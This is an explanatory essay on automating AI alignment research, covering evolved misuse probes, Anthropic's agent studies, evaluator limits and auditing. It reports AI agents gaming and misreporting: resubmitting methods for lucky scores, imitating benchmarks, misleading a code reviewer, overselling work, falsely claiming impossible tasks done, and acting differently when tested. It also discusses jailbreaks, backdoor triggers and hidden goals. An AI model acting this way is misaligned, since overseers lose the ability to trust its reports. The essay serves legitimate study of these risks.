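Most of the improvement came from long prompts. Catching more attacks in them lowered the test error by about 1.5 percentage points, and extra false alarms on them added back about 0.75. Using a maximum naturally leads to more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that might look suspicious.

The team kept long prompts out of the training and validation data for its other probes, to test whether a probe trained on short prompts would also work on long ones. However, the score AlphaEvolve used to select designs included some long prompts. Its probe never trained on them, but the search favored designs that handled them well, so the result on long prompts doesn't show that the gains carried over to an unfamiliar kind of data.

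The score didn't include known jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a model to comply with harmful requests, so the search neither rewarded nor penalised changes in how many the probe missed. AlphaEvolve's probe missed 11.28% of the 17,108 jailbreak prompts in the test, compared with 2.40% for the seed, a difference of about 1,500 prompts. The score also left out automated red-teaming, in which another language model rewrites an attack as part of a story. There, AlphaEvolve's probe missed 27.61% of attacks, compared with 43.39% for the seed.

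The hand-designed probe has almost the same test error but does nearly as well as the seed on jailbreaks and nearly as badly on red-teaming. Test error isn't enough to choose between the probes, because the better choice depends on which attackers Google expects.

The result also depends on how much missed attacks count. An earlier version of the final test gave them a fifth of their later weight. On that version, the seed's test error was 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's was 0.96%, so the improvement disappears. The team raised the weight because its probes were missing far too many attacks. That is a sensible reason, but running a search doesn't show whether the weights are right.

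Kramár and colleagues also tried the designs on public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, with a different language model. The evolved probe and its seed had median scores of 0.9833 and 0.9834, where 1 is perfect. The new design therefore works outside cybersecurity, but it did no better than its seed on these datasets.

### The work around the search

Kramár and colleagues think much of the large early improvement in AlphaEvolve's score came from lucky starting points in training. They reduced this effect by training each design several times during the search. Even so, the final probe improved on the seed by less than they would have expected from the search scores.

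They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt for their automated red-teaming. The red-teaming's success rate at getting past the safeguards in one attempt rose from 20% to 26%, as judged by another language model. In early runs, the score counted a missing response as a success, and the search exploited this until the team changed the rule.

Surprises like this were common. Like the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, the team ran short trial searches and fixed the evaluator before starting longer ones. To find faults, it compared the score with measures that the search wasn't optimising and worked out why those lagged behind. The longer searches often revealed new computing bottlenecks. The team describes this overhead as large but doesn't report the hours, so it's hard to tell whether the search saved labour compared with designing a probe by hand.

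Kramár and colleagues conclude that automating some AI safety research is already possible, and they recommend this kind of search for problems that people can express as one or more numbers. The project as a whole informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but they don't claim that Google deployed the evolved design.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

Anthropic's researchers have tried to automate more of the work, from choosing a training method to testing the trained model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that retrains language models to fix safety failures. The paper reports that the agent reduced failure rates for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak. It also outperformed methods that don't adapt to earlier results.

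The most detailed study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions. One further benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether:

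| Failure | Behaviour | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Conversations in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
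| Deception | Saying something it believes is false, under pressure | New situations that reward deception |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under European data protection law |
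| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants | Game choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Other research groups had written most of these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose three to five for each failure and checked about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark by hand. Fixed rules grade some of the benchmarks, and language models grade others. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an "objective benchmark" determined whether a fix worked. The later version dropped "objective" from that sentence and "Reliably" from the title. Both changes are improvements, since language models do some of the grading.

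For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the training has closed:

*c* = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It then takes the geometric mean of these values, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the three gaps, the ordinary average is about 60%, but the geometric mean is only about 20%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so a method can't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

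Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read about earlier methods, proposed their own and described each one in a short paper before running it. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each approved method was trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their code and a leaderboard, which played much the same role as AlphaEvolve's program database.

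The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For deception, one run reached 82%.

### Did the fixes carry over?

For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then took several leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the best held-out result. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a situation that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

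This is much better evidence than the score alone, because Petri shares no questions with the benchmarks and the team didn't use its results to choose a method. But a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For two failures, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Petri rating (lower is safer) | Untrained | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Best score |
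|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement on Petri. For deception, the top method did no better than one in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative past some point, or that models this small can't become much safer with so little training. The gains may also have continued beyond the middle, but too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure.

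The mismatch was clearer when the team repeated the sycophancy search but accepted only proposals that a language model rated as unusual. The new winner scored higher on the benchmarks than the original winner but did worse in Petri, where it was barely safer than the untrained model.

The variety of benchmarks seems to matter a lot. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Three teams that each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark all improved on their own, but their average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

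### The cost of a safer score

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. According to the study's appendix, instruction following still got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The model trained against reward hacking also lost 10 points in arithmetic. These results don't support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents found fixes without degrading capabilities.

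These methods passed because the tests were small. A model tested on 200 questions could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator counted the drop as more than chance. But none of the ten models improved, and some should have if training had no effect on instruction following. According to the paper, its check can only rule out a collapse.

In two further experiments, 12 agents spent a week training a larger model, with 32 billion parameters in one and 72 billion in the other. Petri scored the model on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Because a model can also look safer by refusing more requests, the agents had to avoid making it refuse harmless requests more often.

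On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48% but failed the refusal check. The best method that passed reached 21.6%. Of the 73 methods the evaluator rejected in that run, 69 had failed this check. The top method's refusal rating rose modestly, from 1.01 to 1.87 on a ten-point scale, but without the check, the search would have reported more than twice the improvement and chosen a less helpful model.

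### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. Each had written a paper about at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them with the same evaluator.

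The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The standard was low on three of the seven, where no human idea scored above zero without failing the capability check. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

Anthropic says it views the result "less as a direct comparison" because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents could revise theirs, and their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed too. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more resources and stronger incentives.

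Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the agents' figure averages their best results over several runs, while the human figure averages all the human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether that 20% is a ratio or percentage points, the best person closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap with a single attempt.

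That person's idea was also very similar to the agents' winning method. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using the model's own honest answers as examples. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict everything.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in language-model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea. Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

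The team also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Results were similar across 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. In a test on jailbreaks, giving the five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared agents with people on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Anthropic presented the study in April 2026 as part of the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are smarter than people.

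The score is the "performance gap recovered", which Claw Times explains in a report on the study. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 70% of answers right and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct labels. If it gets 80% after training on the teacher's labels, its score is 0.5.

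According to Claw Times, Anthropic's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score on held-out test data was 0.23. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, another outside summary, reports that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. In one example, these scores correspond to 74.6% and 89.4% correct answers.

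Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. The difference in scores is striking, but the people in the comparison were tuning four known methods and weren't trying to invent a new one. The evaluator also needs correct labels to calculate the score. People wouldn't have those labels in the situation that motivates the research, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a method would work there.

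According to the outside summary, varied starting points mattered because they kept the agents from converging on the same idea. But the August study found no lasting benefit from different human ideas. The two studies used different problems and models, so both findings could be right.

### Which training methods worked

The August study also produced some knowledge about training methods. For sycophancy, the team repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could try. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create their own examples. When the team also let them train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best result rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4% by first adjusting the copy's activations to make it less sycophantic.

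This suggests that how a model learns from its examples matters more than which examples it gets, at least for sycophancy in one small model. Researchers could use this finding in their own work, which makes it more valuable than another high score. But the team did only one run per restriction and didn't test these methods on the held-out benchmark or in Petri.

Most of the agents' ideas came from the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. The agents contributed mainly by trying many variations and keeping the ones that worked.

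### Cheating by the agents

Anthropic says it had recently learned that Claude can cheat in research tasks by taking test labels from a remote service and by reporting only favourable results. In the August study, Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. After the runs, they used Opus 4.8 to search the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for attempts to cheat.

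Cheating was found in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score through random variation. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

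The agents and the monitor were the same model, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal when it plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

### Training a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also asked whether a weaker model could improve the alignment of a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full training, reached 72%.

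This is an impressive result for so little data, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5. Its 65% comes from the same Petri audit that it spent 60 hours optimising for, whereas the main experiments used Petri as a separate test. Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures in the audit.

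Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to alignment in general. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

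## How much of alignment research could be given an evaluator?

The searches at Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked for classifiers and training methods. Alignment researchers also try to explain how models work inside, look for goals that a model may be hiding, argue that a new model is safe to release, and propose ideas that nobody can test yet. A program can score part of each kind of output. For some kinds that part is nearly the whole claim, and for others it is a small piece of it:

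| Output | Candidate | What a program could score | What people would still have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | A design for a probe or filter | False alarms and missed attacks on labelled requests, and running costs | Whether future attacks will resemble the labelled ones |
| Training fix for a known fault | A training method | How far the fault falls on several benchmarks, and whether other abilities suffer | Whether the fault remains in situations that no benchmark covers, and whether the fix works on later models |
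| Interpretability claim | A statement that some part of a model's internals causes a behaviour | Whether changing that part changes the behaviour as predicted, on new prompts | Whether people have described the part correctly, and whether other parts can cause the same behaviour |
| Audit for hidden goals | An auditing procedure | The share of deliberately planted goals it finds, and its false alarms on models without one | Whether real hidden goals would resemble planted ones |
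| Safety argument for a new model | An estimate of the risk, with the evidence for it | Whether the figures match the logs, the experiments repeat and the arithmetic is right | Whether the experiments are relevant to real use, whether they share a flaw, and what is missing |
| Conceptual proposal | A definition, or a plan for supervising future systems | Whether any formal part is consistent, and whether any prediction has come true | Whether the idea captures the real problem, and whether the plan would work |

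The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement improved. In "normal science" they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but new experiments and mathematics help correct their mistakes. In conceptual research they have to rely on "just thinking about it". Classifiers and training fixes are mostly number-go-up work, while interpretability and audits are closer to normal science. Conceptual proposals belong to the third category by definition, and Carlsmith puts safety arguments at least partly there too, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

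One of Carlsmith's examples of normal science is a 2025 interpretability study by Lindsey and colleagues. They traced how a model worked backwards to decide which false answer to give, then altered the internal features involved to test their explanation. A program could score whether the altered model behaved as predicted, but not whether "working backwards" is the right description of those features.

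Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, thinks people can already measure progress in many areas. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he lists weak-to-strong generalisation, automated audits of released models, and automated attacks on the safeguards around a model. For other areas, he suggests writing a list of grading criteria and refining it until it is hard to exploit. This could cover much of the table's third column, but not the inferences in the last column. Even a good list of criteria needs a learned judge to apply it.

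### An easy case: a misuse classifier

Suppose a company wants a probe that catches requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts label 1,000 such requests and 10,000 harmless ones, which are not used in the search. The winning probe misses 50 of the 1,000 and raises 10 false alarms.

On requests like these, the probe misses about 5% of attacks, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Its false alarm rate is about 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 0.18%. A company that receives a million harmless requests a day can expect between 500 and 1,800 false alarms and decide whether it can tolerate that many. Calculating these figures requires no human judgement beyond the experts' labels.

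Neither the score nor any other calculation on the old requests can predict what attackers will do next. If half of them switch to a wording for which the probe misses 40% of attacks, the overall miss rate rises to 22.5%. The company can usually recover once someone notices the new wording, because experts can then label some examples, add them to the evaluator and run the search again.

### A hard case: a safety argument for a new model

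The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses what it calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be calibrated, so that when a developer says the risk is 1%, it is about 1%.

Suppose a developer runs ten experiments on a new model and finds no sign of scheming. A program can confirm that the experiments ran as described and that the reported numbers are right, but two judgements remain.

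One question is how much the experiments reveal about real use. The developer can't safely put the model in a position to cause serious harm and see what happens, so it has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, probes of the model's internals, or experiments on weaker models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how relevant each substitute is.

The other judgement is how to combine the results. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. Each experiment would miss a scheming model half the time and would never accuse a safe one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten experiments miss a scheming model is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. After ten clean results, the probability of scheming is

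0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01%.

Now suppose that all ten experiments assume the model can't tell when it is in a test. There is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would behave well in every experiment. The chance that all ten miss is now about 5.1%, and the probability of scheming after ten clean results is

0.1 × 0.051 / (0.1 × 0.051 + 0.9) ≈ 0.56%.

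The risk is about 50 times the figure from the first calculation, even though every experiment was sound and every reported number was correct. Running another 90 experiments that share the assumption would only reduce it to 0.55%. The risk estimate depends almost entirely on the 5%, which none of the experiments measures.

The Institute's researchers give a similar example, in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They add that real correlations can be harder to find, because a group of papers may depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. A new ability in the next model could also undermine many results at once. Existing methods for safety arguments can map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but only when people already know about the dependence.

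The researchers suggest a way to score part of this work. An AI agent would replace a large body of research with a few new experiments, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would see only these experiments and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The better its predictions, the higher the score. People could then check a handful of experiments instead of thousands. However, the experiments could get a perfect score by reproducing all the mistakes in the original research.

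### The argument for uneven acceleration

The easy and hard cases suggest an argument about which alignment work AI will speed up:

1. Automated research is most dependable where a score settles the claim.
2. Many central alignment claims concern future or more capable systems, or conditions that no model has yet met, so no score available today can settle them.
3. Scored work will therefore speed up first, and it may crowd out the rest.

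Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could lead to "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments", even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

### Does dependable work need a score?

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, states the first step most confidently in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. The probe has all five, but a safety argument lacks at least the first, because experts can disagree about whether it is good.

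Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to verify. This weakens the evidence, because there are few popular hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. The law may still be roughly right, and the success of evolutionary program search fits it.

The first step also doesn't show that work without a score is unreliable. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that "Evaluation is easier than generation" in alignment research, as in most other fields. People could let AI systems produce the research and spend their own time judging it.

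One of his examples is peer review. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. In an experiment, two separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions. Most papers are rejected, so the committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time. On that assumption, the real committees got about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Review therefore provides real information for little effort, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether an AI system is safe.

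Leike's other argument is harder to dismiss. He argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be "the primary bottleneck to cognitive outsourcing". An ignorant client can't ask for the right thing or tell whether they have received it. If they don't notice a failure, they can't learn from it, so trying again doesn't help. He advises people who hope to hand alignment research to AI to become experts in it themselves.

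Wentworth returned to the point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) with an example from his own house. He expects that researching almost any object there, such as the keyboard or the water bottle, would reveal unnoticed flaws that make his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see.

Leike and Wentworth disagree mainly about whether mistakes in alignment research would show up in time. People can hire lawyers and builders whose work they couldn't do themselves, partly because a collapsed roof is hard to miss and a builder with a bad reputation loses customers. Mistakes in a training method that people can test next week would often show up in time too, but for a theory about systems that don't exist yet, Wentworth has the better case that they wouldn't. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives the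 example of a long debate in 2021 between the prominent alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how quickly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and readers struggled to tell who was right.

Work also becomes harder to judge when it comes from a search or training process that rewards approval. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post by Leike, objected, "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim for it. Training that rewards research for pleasing reviewers also rewards errors they don't notice.

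Leike accepted part of this in 2022, when he pointed out that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a secret trigger in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong with the code.

Current models already give reviewers some reason to worry. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behavior. The UK AI Security Institute quotes figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of attempts.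 Testers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which reviewers of research usually won't know.

The first step of the argument therefore holds, but research can be dependable for reasons other than having a score. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating experimental alignment research because people have a good record of judging experimental science. That record depends on further experiments exposing errors, so it gives little reason for optimism when the next experiment would be releasing a dangerous model.

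### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

When AlphaEvolve works on a mathematical problem, as Wei notes, people want a solution to that one problem, so it doesn't matter whether the winning program works on any other. Most alignment problems lack this advantage because researchers care about a model's answers to test questions only as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), adds that a task suited to this kind of training has to be "resettable", meaning that the system can start again after a failure. A system can retry a failed coding exercise, but there might be no way to start again after a scheming model is released.

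Leike responds to the second step by arguing that people can avoid the hardest claims for now. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust at least as much as themselves. They don't yet need to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. They could judge the model's work because it would be in their own field and at their own level. That model could then take on the next problem.

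Carlsmith similarly argues that building a trustworthy automated researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't require any major conceptual advance that people can't test, though he expects such advances to matter for getting from there to superintelligence.

This plan improves on one huge inference by replacing it with a series of smaller ones. But every handover to a new model still needs a safety assessment, and the errors can add up. If each assessment independently has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, ten handovers have an 18% chance of including at least one such mistake. Later assessments may also be worse, because the models doing the research will be harder for people to follow.

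Researchers can test some of these inferences in advance. In Carlsmith's example, physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can mark only the first two. Researchers train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second. The result is evidence about how a model trained on the first two levels would do on the third. Much of science relies on the same approach to study things that can't yet be observed. The test fails, however, if the model detects when nobody can mark its answers and behaves differently.

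Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he writes, the work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". So he and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers agree that the second step describes a real problem, but disagree about how much useful work people can do before they reach it.

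### Would scored work crowd out the rest?

Some alignment work is already faster. Leike reports that during 2025, Claude went from writing little of his team's research code to writing almost all of it. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies they thought the tools made the remaining staff 11% to 33% more productive. This estimate is based only on the managers' opinions, and the tools have improved a lot since.

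A team's overall gain depends on the work that doesn't get faster. If a share *a* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

For example, suppose a team spends 80 hours on scored work for every 20 hours spent judging what the results mean. If the scored work becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the scored work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said AI must automate 99% or 99.9% of the work for very large gains, which would allow at most a 100-fold or 1,000-fold speed-up.

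If the team keeps working 100 hours, it could move most of its time to judging results, which would be the sensible response to a bottleneck. Or it could keep the split of 80 hours and 20 hours, in which case it would produce ten times as many scored results and have the same 20 hours to judge them. Each result would then get a tenth of the attention. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers warn that reviewers under this kind of pressure are more likely to miss mistakes.

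Wentworth argues that, in this situation, partial progress on a bottleneck is worth more than almost any progress elsewhere. Managers may find this advice hard to follow, because a rising score is easier to show than a better understanding of the problem. This is speculation about incentives, and none of these writers has data on whether alignment teams neglect work they can't score.

Carlsmith, however, argues that automated experiments could help with the conceptual work by testing better ways to evaluate it. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would free people to do much more research.

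In a reply to Leike's 2026 post, a reader disputes the idea that judgement is a separate part of the job, since someone who writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. Such decisions can be small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI agent that names the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested, which would make the score worthless even though the program ran perfectly.

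How alignment research compares with capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, may matter more than how much of alignment research could be given an evaluator. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader points out that people can ultimately measure capabilities by something like revenue, while judging alignment depends on fallible people. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Capabilities research might therefore be easier to automate no matter how hard alignment researchers work. Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies' strong financial reason to develop better evaluation, which they also need for many other products, but he worries that it might arrive too late.

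The evidence for the third step is therefore mixed. Scored work is getting faster first, as the argument predicts, but whether it displaces unscored work depends on how people use the time they save.

### Models with planted faults

When an alignment claim is hard to score because it rests on an inference, researchers can try to create cases where they already know the answer. For audits, they train a model to have a hidden goal, then ask people who don't know the goal to find it. A program can compare the auditors' answer with the real goal, although it may need a learned judge to recognise the same goal in different words.

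In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting its reward system, and three of them found the goal. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to many hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. It also varies how hard the researchers trained each model to conceal its behaviour, because a model that discloses its behaviour when asked is easy to catch and is a poor test of whether a tool would work on one that conceals it. AuditBench builds on earlier work that replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which lets researchers repeat a test many times.

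Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Auditors' access to the models also matters. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, described in *AuditBench*, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

The main danger is that planted goals may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Suppose an audit finds 75% of planted goals and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If it finds natural goals equally often, and a new model has a 10% chance of having one, passing the audit should lower that chance to about 3%. But if the audit finds only 30% of natural goals, passing lowers the chance only to about 8%. Developers can't tell from the testbed which rate applies to natural goals, because all the goals in it were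 planted.

Carlsmith suggests using the same approach for conceptual work. Researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't detect them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help them do so. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a version for whole bodies of research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors, and another would use AI assistance to look for them. Tests like these would at least give a false acceptance rate for mistakes that people know how to make.

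### Formal proofs

If alignment researchers could state their claims in a formal language, a proof checker would give them an evaluator that is very hard to exploit. The 2026 results on Erdős problems show that the best models can sometimes settle open questions this way. Some alignment work is already mathematical. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2024 attempt by Christiano and colleagues to define when it is possible to defend a model against backdoors, which are secret triggers that change its behaviour.

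Proofs may also be useful for the ordinary software around a model. For example, a proof could establish that an isolated environment never lets the code inside it read a certain file. Leike refers to an obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of hidden flaw. But developers don't need to decide this for every program, because they could require an AI system to supply a proof with its code and reject any code that comes without one.

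As in mathematics, a valid proof can mislead people if it proves the wrong statement. Mathematicians usually agree on what their terms mean, but scheming and honesty have no accepted formal definitions. Even a proof that an AI system can't read a file doesn't rule out that it gets the same information by asking an employee. Statements that are easier for a program to prove may have less to do with what people want to know about a model's goals.

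### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or another model decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. The hope is that a debater defending a false answer will have to rely on a false step, which the other debater can point out. The judge would then need to assess only that step rather than the whole argument.

Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests having one AI system argue for the true answer and another for a false one, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer at the start picks the right side. He also suggests using recent results in string theory that the models haven't seen, with physicists from other fields as judges. If the judges reach the right conclusions, debate has extended what they can evaluate.

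The most relevant recent result is disappointing, though it didn't test debate alone. Leike reports that Anthropic's team spent a good part of 2025 trying to extend human oversight to hard, fuzzy tasks and "haven't really made much progress". His best guess is that the tasks for which the team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had little to improve. The problem may therefore be the available tasks rather than the techniques. Earlier evidence was more favourable. In work Leike described in 2022, a model's criticism helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, though the task wasn't hard for them.

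Debate can mislead a judge if both debaters overlook the same problem, as two copies of one model may. In the example of the ten experiments, a good debater could challenge the assumption that the experiments share, but only if it noticed that assumption. The judge would then have to decide whether the assumption has a 5% or a 0.5% chance of being false. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers argue that debate has no good way to settle this, because it was designed to break a claim into logical steps rather than combine uncertain, overlapping evidence.

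### Judges calibrated on settled cases

Researchers can also use a learned judge and measure its mistakes on cases with known answers. These could be research questions that people answered after the judge's training data ended, or problems that are easy for a specialist but hard for the judge. For forecasts, Carlsmith suggests asking a model about events that have happened since its training.

Anthropic already relies on a learned judge for its overall measure of alignment, an automated audit that works much like Petri. Leike says this measure guided much of the work that made the company's models better behaved during 2025. He also calls it very imperfect, partly because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests. The model ended up less aware of being tested and also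 better behaved. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, but it doesn't show how often the judge approves a model it should reject.

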